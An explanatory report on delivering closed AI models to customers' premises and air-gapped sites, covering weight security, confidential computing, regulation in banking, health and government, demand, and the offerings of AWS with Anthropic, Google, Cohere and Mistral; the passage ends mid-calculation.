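# On-Premises and Air-Gapped Deployment of Closed AI Models

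## What it means to install a closed model in someone else's building

On-premises deployment of a closed AI model means running the model on hardware inside a customer's own facility while its developer keeps its contents secret. Most users of the leading AI models instead reach them over the internet, in data centers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced on December 2 that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models on-premises for the first time, and named the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among those interested. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers OpenAI's models in the same way.

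Installing a closed model on a customer's premises is awkward for the developer, because it sells access to the model while keeping the weights secret, and the file containing those weights has to be in the customer's building.

### A model as a file

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them during training by running enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, nearly all of which are weights.

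Inference is the use of the finished weights. Software turns the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights in the order set by the model's architecture (its fixed layout of operations), and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights stay the same throughout. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who owns the weights file or where it is stored, so a copy on someone else's machine works as well as the original, even without the developer's help, consent or knowledge.

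A closed model is one whose developer does not publish the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) contrasts it with an open-weight model, whose developer releases the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into numbered pieces), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The paper also equates closed models with hosted ones, which outsiders can reach only through a provider's service. This does not hold for on-premises deployment, where the weights, tokenizer and code must all be at the customer's site for the model to run. The model stays closed only as long as the customer can use these components without being able to read or copy them.

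A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, the thief also needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. RAND's cost figures are old now, but they show how much a thief saves by not having to train the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while inference cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, roughly 750 words. A customer's site already has both the computing power and the architecture, since the customer needs chips to run the model and the installed software embodies the architecture. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. By early 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

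The file is large, though perhaps smaller than people imagine. Take a model with a trillion weights and store each in one byte:

- 1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte (TB)
- 10 gigabits per second = 1.25 gigabytes per second
- 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. It fits on a portable drive, and a 10 Gbit/s network link, which is ordinary data center equipment, can copy it elsewhere in about 27 minutes. Size and transfer time grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with three trillion takes up 6 TB and can be copied in 80 minutes. Compressing the trillion weights to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality, reduces the file to 500 GB and the transfer to under seven minutes.

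RAND argued that the size of frontier weights, which reach terabytes, should make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That seems right for a developer's own data center, where the developer watches the outgoing links and can slow them down. The argument is much weaker in a customer's building, where the customer may well run the network and somebody could carry out a drive without using any link. Size still helps, because nobody can memorize terabytes of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) compares weights with research know-how, which is spread over documents, code and people's heads, and some of which can leak in a brief conversation. Weights are a single digital object, which one can at least try to lock up.

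A competitor can also imitate a model without copying its weights, by training another model on its answers. This method, called distillation, produces an approximation of the original. Customers of a hosted service can attempt it too, so it is a different problem from theft of the weights.

### Where the machine stands, who runs it, and what it connects to

People use "on-premises" loosely, for very different arrangements. Strictly, the term means only that the machine is in the customer's building, regardless of who administers it or whether it connects to an outside network.

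The operator is the party that administers the machines, and it may be the developer, a cloud company, a contractor or the customer. In the arrangement Amazon describes, the customer supplies floor space and electricity, while AWS installs and runs the equipment. The customer owns the room but has no administrator's password. At the other extreme, a customer may install a vendor's software on servers it already owns and run everything itself. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* comes in both forms, and in a third with no connection to Google or the public internet.

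Running a machine can involve two roles. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on groups of servers, separates the party that racks and cables the hardware from the party that controls the software layer beneath the workload. The same company usually fills both roles in a public cloud, but different parties can fill them in a customer's building. A customer who hires an outside operator still has physical access to the hardware.

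A connected site is an on-premises installation with a network link to its vendor, while an air-gapped site has no network link to the outside. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes the usual workaround, which is to copy data to a removable device such as a USB drive and carry it across. Model updates and licenses also have to arrive on such media or through some other controlled transfer. An air gap is a serious but not absolute obstacle to a remote attacker, and RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

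An on-premises system can stay connected to its vendor without sending out the customer's data. Engineers divide the system's traffic into a data plane (here, the prompts and answers) and a control plane (the management commands that start, stop, update or reconfigure the machines). A bank can keep its data plane inside its walls while a vendor's staff restart its servers from another continent. This appeals to customers, but for the developer the control plane is the more sensitive of the two, because the administrative powers that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list include duplicating a service and rewriting its security policy. An operator with those powers may be able to copy a machine, including its stored files.

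### Whom the developer has to fear

In a public cloud, the customer worries about the host. *Security Model*, part of the Canadian AI developer Cohere's documentation, explains that without special protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in its machines' memory, including customers' prompts. Most of this worry disappears if the customer houses and runs the machine itself. But the ability to read the memory then passes to the customer, and the most valuable thing in it, the model's weights, belongs to the developer.

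Developers have some experience running models on hardware they do not own. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scattering a model's weights around a chip's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give up physical control of the hardware when they deploy on other companies' machines. *Tyche* (2025), a system for isolating programs from one another, assumes what it calls full mutual distrust. The user hides prompts from the cloud company and the model's owner, the owner hides weights from the cloud company and the user, and the cloud company trusts neither.

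Pattern Labs and Anthropic work with the same three parties, and they list delivering a model to a customer's premises without sharing it with the customer as one use of their design. But when the customer runs its own machines, only two parties remain, because the customer both owns the data and hosts the computation. There is no separate cloud company that would risk its business by betraying either side. The customer also has reason to be suspicious, since it is letting a vendor's software, which it may be unable to inspect, into its most sensitive facilities.

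To distrust a customer in this sense is not to accuse it of anything. Most banks presumably have no plan to steal a language model. But a bank has staff, suppliers and a government, and the developer chose none of them. RAND interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 methods of stealing weights, with a developer's own premises in mind. Sorted instead by who can get near a machine on a customer's site, the suspects are these:

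- An employee of the customer, most obviously a system administrator or a technician with a badge. Outsiders may have bribed or threatened this person, or placed them in the job to begin with; RAND lists all three. Its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.
- The customer as an organization. Management might decide to keep using the model after the contract ends, or to take it apart for a product of its own. RAND files physical access to machines under "unauthorized," a heading that makes little sense for the owner of the building.
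- An outside intruder, who comes in over the network or through a window. The defenses this person has to beat are the customer's, and they may be better or worse than the developer's.
- A state that can compel the customer, by court order, by secret demand or by force. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. Its list of methods runs as far as military takeover.
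- A maintenance contractor, who replaces failed drives and cables and so has a legitimate reason to open the rack. RAND mentions a USB cable, on sale for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

These potential attackers can also work together, as when a state recruits the contractor. RAND's feasibility scores don't carry over to this setting, because RAND scored most methods against an average technology company with only basic defenses, and the company was always the victim. A customer's site may have far better guards and still be more dangerous if those guards work for the party that wants the file.

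### Locking a file that has to be open to work

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can restore it. Weights can be encrypted at rest (on a disk) and in transit (across a network), and both techniques are routine. If the terabyte of weights on the portable drive in the example were encrypted, a thief without the key would have no immediate use for it.

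The weights are hardest to protect during inference, because the arithmetic uses their actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on numbers while they stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require. A chip in the customer's building therefore has to work with the weights in readable form whenever the model answers a question.

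Encryption in use, sold as confidential computing, tries to keep the readable form of the weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the administrator cannot reach it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines a TEE as a processor feature that shields one computation from everything else on the same machine. An administrator can ordinarily inspect any program on a machine, but the hardware prevents both the administrator and the operating system from accessing a TEE's memory and disables the debugging tools that would expose its workings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds a requirement for narrow input and output channels, so that the protected program cannot leak the weights by accident or by design.

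Remote attestation lets the developer check from a distance that the TEE is real and is running the right program. The hardware computes a short checksum of the software it has loaded and signs it with its own secret key, and the developer compares the signed checksum with that of the program it approved. If the signature is valid and the checksums match, the developer's key server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the TEE can open. This step is called key release. Someone who swaps in a program that writes the weights to a disk will produce a different checksum and should get no key. A sealed appliance is a server or rack, supplied by a vendor as a unit, that uses these methods to run the model while denying its owner access to the weights.

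How much this achieves depends on who is attacking. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose definitions Pattern Labs and Anthropic use, aims only to make the attack not worth mounting, rather than impossible. *C8s* assumes that whoever installs the machine will not probe the memory wiring, swap memory modules or use the chip's debugging ports. That is a reasonable assumption about a large cloud company, but on a customer's premises the installer is the customer or somebody the customer let in.

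Developers therefore have reason to add other measures. Model DRM, named after the digital rights management used for films and music, covers technical measures that restrict where, when or by whom a delivered model can be run. It often includes a license token, a signed file that permits use of the model on stated machines until a stated date. A fingerprint is a hidden mark that the developer places in one customer's copy. It does not itself prevent copying or unauthorized use, but it helps the developer identify whose copy leaked.

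## Why banks, hospitals, industry and governments ask for it

Protecting model weights on a customer's premises is expensive and awkward, so a developer would presumably rather keep its models in-house. Customers who want on-premises delivery often cite the law. The table shows what five commonly cited sets of rules require.

| Rules | Air gap? | Data kept in the country? | Customer's own building? |
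|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms: Digital Operational Resilience Act | No | No | No |
| South Korean financial firms: network separation | Internal systems separate from the internet, with a growing list of exemptions | Not under this rule | No |
| Turkish banks: information systems regulation | No | Yes | No |
| US health records: HIPAA | No | No | No |
| US classified information | Separate from the public internet | Approved facilities only | No |

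None of these rules requires the machine to be in the customer's own building. Some customers choose on-premises deployment because it is a convenient way to comply with a narrower rule, and the rest prefer it.

### Banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, works mainly through contracts. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, it does not require anyone to store or process data in the Union. A bank's contract must name the countries where the supplier will provide the service and process the data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs a tested plan for moving the work to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its business.

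An on-premises rack that a vendor runs doesn't free the bank from these duties. A closed model may make the exit plan harder to write, since the bank can't keep the weights when it leaves the vendor.

Turkish banks must keep their primary and secondary systems in Turkey. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted data residency obligation in Turkish Regulation on Information Systems* explains that primary systems include the hardware, software and data that carry out banking activities, and that secondary systems are the backups. A bank cannot avoid the rule by outsourcing, because an outside supplier's systems count as the bank's own for this purpose, according to Cakmak's *Regulation on Banks Information Systems and Electronic Banking Services*, which dates the regulation to March 2020. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists the requirement.

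Turkish banks can still use the cloud. Mondaq's *New regulation on bank IT systems and electronic banking services* notes that a bank may rent cloud hardware reserved for it alone, but needs the regulator's approval to use hardware shared with other supervised institutions. A developer with suitable capacity in an Istanbul data center could therefore serve a Turkish bank lawfully. A developer without that capacity could install a rack in the bank, which may partly explain Akbank's interest in Claude.

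South Korea comes closest to requiring an air gap. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) traces its network-separation rules to a cyberattack that paralyzed banks and broadcasters. Since 2013, financial firms have had to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, so they need an exemption to connect those networks to a hosted model. A model installed entirely inside the internal network needs no such connection, but a rack with a management link to a foreign cloud company might well need its own exemption, so on this point the rules favor air-gapped sites.

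The regulator, the Financial Services Commission, has been loosening the rules in stages:

- **August 2024:** It announced a roadmap for easing the rules, which allowed firms to use generative AI and cloud software with case-by-case approval. According to Choi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, firms can get permission to process pseudonymized credit data with generative AI, and the regulator may insist on particular contract terms with overseas AI providers.
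- **April 2026:** It let firms use cloud software on internal networks without individual approval. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) excludes software that handles personal identification or credit information.
- **June 2026:** It granted temporary exemptions for using AI in cybersecurity. The Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) describes a second round, open to 75 firms, from which the regulator would choose 15 for one-year exemptions.
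- **November 2026:** It announced a task force that is to plan a replacement for the rules by the first quarter of 2027. Do (2026), in *Financial Sector Speeds Up AI Transition*, reports that under the plans of December 1, only firms with advanced security would escape network separation altogether.

The regulator reasons that banks need AI to fight attackers who use AI, and that isolation keeps banks from using the best of it. Park reports 40 security incidents at 37 financial companies in about five weeks, all while the separation rules were in force. These incidents hardly prove separation useless, because separation doesn't protect a bank's public website and other outward-facing servers. Hwang Suk-jin, a security professor whom Park quotes, would keep separation but vary its degree with the sensitivity of each system. If Korea takes that advice, customer databases will probably be among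 the last systems to lose their isolation, and the rules will still create some demand for on-premises AI there.

### Hospitals, industry and government

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, doesn't require hospitals to process patient records on their own premises or keep them in the United States. A hospital may send records to a cloud company that signs a business associate agreement, a contract binding the company to protect the records and report breaches. Running a model in-house can simplify the paperwork, because a vendor that only supplies software and never has access to patient records generally doesn't need to sign such an agreement. A vendor that administers the hospital's machines may still need to sign one. A hospital may have other good reasons to insist on local processing, such as the cost of a breach or a stricter state rule.

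Export controls cover some of the technical data that manufacturers and energy companies hold, but their reasons are otherwise mostly commercial, such as protecting trade secrets. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, lists chipmakers and trading firms among the customers Anthropic has in mind. A single leak can destroy much of the value of a chip design or trading strategy, so its owner has reason to keep prompts in the building even when the law would allow them to leave.

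The legal requirement is strictest for US classified work. Agencies may process classified information only on systems approved for its level of secrecy, and these systems are separate from the public internet. The separation applies to a whole network, which can be very large. SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to Secret, connects sites around the world. AWS and Microsoft also run isolated data centers for classified customers, and a developer can serve several agencies from one of them. An agency needs a model in its own building when the classified cloud doesn't reach it or when a program's rules forbid sharing machines.

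### Foreign control and withdrawal of service

Buyers outside the United States have another reason, which they usually call sovereignty. They worry that a foreign government will access their data and that a foreign supplier will stop serving them.

The first worry is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. It requires a provider under US jurisdiction to comply with a valid American legal order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad. Moving the data to Frankfurt therefore doesn't help if an American company runs the data center. Dubach's *How DORA Made Sovereignty a Bank Problem* also cites Section 702, a US surveillance power that allows collection from American communications providers without a warrant. But the EU's Data Act, Dubach explains, requires providers of data-processing services to take measures against certain kinds of foreign government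 access, so an American provider could face conflicting obligations.

The campaign group HRIF.EU (2025) argued in an open letter to the EU institutions that DORA's contract rules should lead to protection against laws like the CLOUD Act. This reads too much into the rules. The article it cites requires the parties to set out their rights and obligations in writing. Elsewhere, DORA requires banks to consider how effectively a supplier's home country enforces the law, but it does not require them to avoid American suppliers.

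HRIF.EU illustrates the second worry with Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent. After Western sanctions hit the parent in 2022, suppliers cut the bank off, and it went bankrupt. Few banks are in that position, but European officials now worry about dependence more generally. In *Beyond simplification*, Buttigieg (2026), a Maltese financial supervisor, complained that the European Commission's latest proposal to revise its digital laws has no framework for technological sovereignty.

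An on-premises rack run by an American company may still help protect data from American legal demands. AWS states that its newest hardware prevents anyone, including AWS, from reading what the customer processes. If that is true, AWS would have little readable data to surrender. But Cornelißen found no independent test of the claim, and no answer from AWS or Anthropic about how far the CLOUD Act applies to such a rack. AWS still administers the machines and supplies their software, and a court could conceivably decide that this amounts to control of the data.

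An on-site rack gives the customer much less protection against losing access to the model. Cornelißen points out that AWS and Anthropic decide which models are available in which country, and that a change of terms or an export ban would be beyond the customer's control. The customer might keep the equipment but would have nothing useful to run on it.

A customer that runs its own air-gapped site is better protected, because the vendor neither holds its data nor can shut the model off remotely. A developer that issues time-limited licenses can still decline to renew them.

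### How much demand there is

Reliable figures on demand for on-premises AI are scarce, and most are indirect. *Supervisor Considers Fully Lifting Network Separation* (Lee, 2026) reports a count by South Korea's financial supervisor, which found that financial firms had adopted an average of 6.9 AI services each, up 24%. This shows that the firms want AI, but not where they run it.

The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026) reports that, after the Korean regulator began allowing cloud use, 32 firms had permission to run 85 cloud programs by January. At least for office software, many firms seem to have kept it in-house because the rules required it. The first round of AI security exemptions attracted less interest. Do (2026), in *AI Attacks Must Be Stopped with AI*, cites a lawmaker's figure that 20 of 49 eligible firms applied.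 The lawmaker blamed the terms, under which a firm had to spend heavily to use an exemption that lasted a year, with no provision for extending it.

Vendors report stronger demand. Go.AI, a Chicago company, sells an appliance that runs open-weight models on the customer's premises. Nexithon Technologies' *Go.AI's $85M Bet That Regulated AI Never Leaves the Building* (2026) reports that it has more than 200 customers, including banks, insurers, hospitals and manufacturers, which together send 12.5 million queries a day. These are the company's own numbers. Its $85 million funding round is better evidence, but of what investors expect rather than what customers have bought. Knight's *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute* (2026) reports that Bryan Cantrill thinks enterprises want to own their computing power. His company, Oxide, sells on-premises computers, so he has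 a commercial interest in that view.

There is very little evidence about demand for closed models on-premises. Amazon named three interested organizations when it announced on-premises Claude, and Cornelißen notes that none is European. This gives little support to the idea that European concerns about sovereignty will drive demand for the product, although it is only days old.

### Running an open-weight model alone

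A simpler option for a customer that wants independence is to download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware. No vendor needs access to the machine. The developer can stop publishing new versions but has no technical way to recall a downloaded copy. The model also works on an air-gapped site without a license server or a sealed appliance, because its weights are already public.

Suppliers already sell air-gapped AI to the customers that closed developers would like to reach. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, describes a package for US government agencies built on Nvidia's open models. The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, which no closed developer is likely to allow. Nvidia also cites research that about two-thirds of companies already use open models. Even if that figure is right, a company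 needs to use only one open model somewhere to be counted.

The main drawback is lower quality. Whitehouse (2026), in *Why locally hosted models are not the answer*, observes that open-weight models consistently score below the leading closed ones on complex logic and multi-step problems. This may not matter for sorting documents or answering questions about company policy, but it matters more when the model has to work through a long task by itself.

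Hardware limits the choice further. Go.AI's appliance has eight Nvidia H100 chips with 640 GB of memory in total, and the company says it can run models of up to 405 billion parameters. At one byte each, that many parameters take up 405 GB, leaving 235 GB for the working data of users' conversations. At two bytes each, they would need 810 GB and wouldn't fit. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and wouldn't fit even at one byte each, so Nexithon Technologies is wrong to consider the limit high enough for the largest open-weight models in circulation.

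### The case against on-premises AI

Some of the objections apply to any model run on the customer's premises, open or closed. In the opinion piece *Running on-premise in an agentic world*, Gates (2026) calls on-premises AI costly, slow and quickly outdated.

The cost depends mostly on how busy the machine is. A cloud customer pays for what it uses, while the owner of a machine pays the same whether or not the machine is in use. If the machine is busy a fifth of the time, each answer costs about five times as much as it would at full load. Nexithon Technologies calculates that Go.AI handles an average of 62,500 queries a day per customer and calls this a steady workload, but a daily average doesn't show when the queries arrive. Bank staff mostly work in the daytime, and if all 62,500 queries arrive in eight hours, the machine sits idle for the other sixteen. A cloud company can fill such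 gaps with other customers' work.

Owned hardware also becomes outdated. Nvidia releases a new generation of data center chips roughly every two years, and the H100 dates from 2022, so a bank that installed Go.AI's H100-based appliance in 2026 started with older chips. Renting the equipment shifts the risk of obsolescence to the vendor, which will presumably charge for taking it on.

A connected site can get new models at about the same time as the vendor's cloud customers, but an air-gapped site has to wait for someone to bring in and approve each new model and security fix. When models are improving quickly, a delay of a few months can erase much of a closed model's lead over the open-weight model the customer could have used instead.

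On-premises AI can still be worthwhile for an organization with a heavy, steady workload, or one whose compliance department would take a year to approve a cloud service. For many others, a hosted model with a good contract is probably cheaper and better.

### Why closed developers ship anyway

A bank that refuses to send out its data will not buy a hosted service at any price. If a closed developer offers nothing else, the bank will use an open-weight model or go without, and the developer earns nothing. The longer the developer waits to offer an alternative, the harder the bank is to win, because once it has bought hardware, adapted an open model to its documents and built its software around that model, a closed model has to be enough better to justify switching.

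Open-weight models also reduce what a developer stands to lose from theft, because stealing a closed model gains a thief less if a free one is nearly as good. This should make developers more willing to ship models slightly below their best. Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are available on premises, while access to the Fable models depends on the country. That fits this explanation, but export policy could explain the restriction just as well, and no developer seems to have said publicly that open-weight competition forced it to offer on-premises deployment.

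Amazon released its own open-weight model in the same week that it announced on-premises Claude (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*). Amazon can rent out the hardware whichever model a customer picks, but Anthropic has to persuade the customer that Claude is good enough to justify using locked hardware.

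## Three ways closed models are delivered to customer sites

The developer of a closed model can deliver it to a customer's site on a rack that a cloud company runs, as software for the customer's own servers, or by installing it directly in a government facility. The delivery method largely determines who administers the machines, who can read the weights, and whether the developer can still reach the model after delivery.

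### Claude and OpenAI models on an AWS rack

AWS launched AI Factories on December 2, 2025, to sell its cloud hardware to organizations that already had data center space. AWS (2025) advertised "immediate access to leading foundation models" at launch, but Claude did not become available until December 2, 2026. The customer provides electricity, cooling and space, which can be rented in a shared data center. AWS provides the storage, the network and the AI chips, which can be its own Trainium processors, Nvidia GPUs or a mixture. AWS authorizes only its own personnel to operate the equipment.

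An AI Factory runs Bedrock on site, so little changes for programmers who already use Claude through this AWS service, which offers many developers' models through one interface. An employee's prompt travels over a private line from the customer's network to the rack, where chips run Claude, and the answer returns by the same route. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) places all of this inside the customer's "security perimeter". Cornelißen adds that customers can use the local model with two Anthropic applications, Claude Code for programming and Claude Cowork for office work.

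The rack is still part of AWS's cloud. AWS ties each installation to a parent Region, a cluster of data centers that serves one part of the world. The installation appears in the customer's account as another Availability Zone (a data center, or a small group of them, within a Region), and administrators control it through the Region's web console and programming interfaces. At least part of the control plane is therefore off site. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), the data plane stays on site unless the customer chooses to use services in the Region.

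A customer could send data off-site without noticing. Two popular AWS databases, DynamoDB and Aurora, run in the Region, so a programmer who stores employees' chat histories in either one sends them out of the building. Amazon announced Claude Managed Agents, a preview service for building software agents, on the same day as on-premises Claude, but Managed Agents runs in AWS's cloud rather than in the rack.

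The link lets AWS patch the machines and, presumably, withdraw a model. Cornelißen found that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes a way to run the installation entirely offline. AWS's FAQ also doesn't cover how long a rack would keep working if it lost its connection to the Region. A bank would want the model to keep running for weeks after a cable was cut, while a developer worried about theft would want it to stop within hours.

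Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that customers in a limited number of regions can run Fable as well as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The vendors have not published a list of countries. Cornelißen reports that new models reach the racks when they reach AWS's Regions, so on-premises customers shouldn't fall behind cloud customers.

The evidence that closed model weights are going into customers' buildings is weaker for OpenAI than for Claude. AWS offers "OpenAI models" with inference entirely inside the customer's data center, but doesn't say which models. Bedrock carries both open-weight and closed OpenAI models, so the phrase could mean only the open-weight ones. Business Quarter takes it to include proprietary models. That reading is plausible because OpenAI (2026) announced on December 1 that developers could build with Astra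 and its other frontier models on Bedrock, but being available on Bedrock in the cloud doesn't mean a model is available on a customer's premises.

AWS estimates that installation takes about three to six months, depending on the configuration and the supply of parts. That period starts when the customer hands over a finished data center, and preparing the data center may take longer than the installation. One system AWS offers connects up to 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A rack with 72 of them draws roughly 120 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and needs liquid cooling. A bank with spare space in its server room may not have enough power to run one.

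Amazon describes Akbank, Petrobras and Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes software for lawyers, as "looking to bring Claude on-premises". Wheatley writes that Akbank is already using it for customer support and risk management. Amazon's wording is safer to rely on, since a new installation takes months and Claude had only just become available. Petrobras's endorsement on AWS's website praises AI Factories in general but doesn't mention Claude.

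Forlex mentions Claude, and its co-chief executive, Daniel Bichuetti, says many law firms need client data to stay in their own data centers. But few law firms could house a rack of this kind. AWS lets several organizations share an installation as a "trusted community", which would spread the cost, but most of the firms would then be sending confidential client data to someone else's building. They might accept that if the building were in Brazil and they trusted its owner.

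### What protects Claude from the customer

Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". Neither company has published the requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they concern the chips, the building, the people or all of these.

Most of what Amazon has published about security concerns the customer's data rather than the model. *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic* (Albertson, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying at the launch conference, "Not even Amazon employees can access your data." Anthropic needs the reverse guarantee, that the customer can't get at Claude. The same hardware might provide both. AWS's Nitro system isolates running programs from the people who administer the machine. It is supposed to keep everyone out, which ought to include the customer whose building it sits in. *AWS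 вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays Amazon's claim that the latest version, Nitro v7, is one reason Anthropic agreed to on-premises use. Another reason, presumably, is that AWS's own employees run the machines.

AWS says customers can manage the encryption keys for their own data and even store them outside AWS, but neither AWS nor Anthropic has said who holds the key to the model weights. It is presumably one of the two companies, since encryption wouldn't keep the weights from a customer who held the key. If Anthropic holds it, Anthropic can refuse to release it to a rack that fails attestation. If AWS holds it, Anthropic has to trust AWS to refuse, even when the rack belongs to one of AWS's largest customers.

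Staffing raises a similar problem. AWS is willing to agree on the nationality or security clearance of the people who work on site. This is a sensible thing for a government to want, because it keeps foreigners away from the machines that process its secrets. But it also lets the government narrow the pool of people with physical access to the machines that hold Anthropic's weights, and a technician with a national clearance has obligations to the state that granted it. AWS would answer that its operators cannot log in to the hosts or read their memory, so protecting the weights from on-site staff depends heavily on that claim about Nitro being true.

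Cornelißen found no outside review of that claim. Such a review would help only if the reviewers had tried to extract a model with physical access to the rack, which is different from testing whether AWS's staff can read prompts remotely. AWS also doesn't publish a price. It quotes one after assessing the site with the customer, based on the location, the scale and the choice of chips and services. Without a public price, outsiders can't judge whether on-premises Claude will suit a few dozen very large organizations or several thousand large ones. Cornelißen also found nothing about who owns the weights in the rack. Presumably Anthropic does, and AWS wipes or removes the drives when the contract ends, but a customer should expect to see that in writing.

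### Gemini with no link to Google

Google made its Gemini models generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud in August 2025, fifteen months before Claude went on-premises. At the same time, it offered a preview for connected sites. The early customers Google named included several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI.

An air-gapped Google installation runs the management console, the system that checks users' identities and the programming interfaces on site. Its data plane and control plane are both in the building, whereas an AI Factory keeps its data plane there but shares its control plane with a distant Region. The Google installation can therefore serve customers whose rules forbid any outside connection, which AWS's version of Claude apparently can't.

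Google gives up the ability to monitor the machines, push an urgent security fix or turn Gemini off. It depends on the operator to install each new version, and it won't know if the operator leaves the old one running. The weights also have to be decrypted without a key server at Google, so the means of decrypting them must already be on site in some form. Google says it protects Gemini there with confidential computing on both the CPUs and the GPUs, but it doesn't explain in its product announcements who controls the keys.

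Unlike Anthropic, Google can deliver its model without relying on a partner to protect it, because it also wrote the cloud software and can supply the staff. But Google also allows third parties to run the installation, and then it does depend on a partner. In Luxembourg, a company called Clarence, set up by the telecommunications company Proximus and the data center company LuxConnect, operates a disconnected cloud built on Google's technology. European customers like such arrangements because the administrators work for a local company. If such an operator also offers Gemini, the weights sit in a building Google doesn't own, on a network it can't reach, and are managed by people it doesn't employ, so Google has to rely on hardware and contracts to protect them.

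Garman also claimed at the AWS conference that no other cloud provider could promise to keep its own employees away from customers' data. This seems too strong. If a contractor runs an air-gapped site, Google's employees can't access the data because they have no connection to the machine. Garman may have meant that AWS can administer a machine without being able to see what is on it, which is a more interesting achievement and more useful to Anthropic.

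Google's air-gapped platform has had something closer to an outside review than AWS can show for on-premises Claude. The US government has authorized the platform for information up to Top Secret, and such authorizations involve long and intrusive inspections. But the inspectors work for the customer, so they check whether the platform will protect the government's secrets from foreign spies and careless users. They have no particular reason to test whether the government could extract Gemini's weights, since that risk falls on Google.

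### Software on the customer's own servers

Cohere and the French developer Mistral often deliver their models without special hardware. The customer buys or rents ordinary GPU servers, runs them itself and installs the model like any other business software. Cohere calls this private deployment, and in May 2025 it said about 85% of its business came from it. That figure includes models in customers' rented cloud accounts as well as in their own buildings. Even so, Cohere is unusual in getting most of its business this way, which Anthropic has just begun to try.

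Cohere gives each new customer a license key and a list of containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. The customer logs in to an online container registry with the key, downloads the container for its model and starts it on a server with enough GPUs. The container then answers requests from the customer's other software, and the prompts never go to Cohere. For an air-gapped site, someone downloads the container on a connected machine and carries it to the isolated network.

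The license key in this procedure controls who may download the container and doesn't decrypt the weights. After the download, the container is a file on the customer's disk, and the customer's administrators can copy it like any other file.

For practical purposes, the customer then has readable weights. Cohere could encrypt the weights inside the container and have the program decrypt them when it starts. This would protect the weights in a stray backup, but an administrator could still read the decrypted weights in an ordinary server's memory. Only a trusted execution environment would prevent that, and Cohere's instructions specify the number and type of GPUs but don't ask for processors running in a protected mode. A customer willing to break the contract could extract the weights with the help of a competent engineer.

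Cohere would lose little if someone stole a customer's copy of Command A, because the weights are already free to download. Cohere published them in March 2025, when Command A was its most capable text model, under a license that forbids commercial use. A bank that pays for Command A is paying for permission to use it commercially and for support. Theft would do more harm with the models that Cohere keeps to itself, including its Embed models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning, and its Rerank models, which sort search results.

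Mistral also offers both open and closed models. For the open ones, its documentation recommends vLLM, a free inference program that loads ordinary weight files from a disk, so customers have the same readable weights that anyone can download. It is less clear how Mistral delivers closed models such as Mistral Medium 3. Mistral released that model in May 2025 without publishing the weights, but advertised that customers could run it in their own environments on as few as four GPUs. The company has not advertised a sealed format for such models. An employee of one early customer leaked a working copy of a Mistral model in 2024, so at least that customer had weights it could read.

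The four GPUs also put a ceiling on the size of the file. If they are the common kind with 80 GB of memory each, they hold 320 GB between them, and the weights have to fit with some room to spare. A 10 Gbit/s link could copy a file of that size in a little over four minutes:

- 4 GPUs × 80 GB = 320 GB
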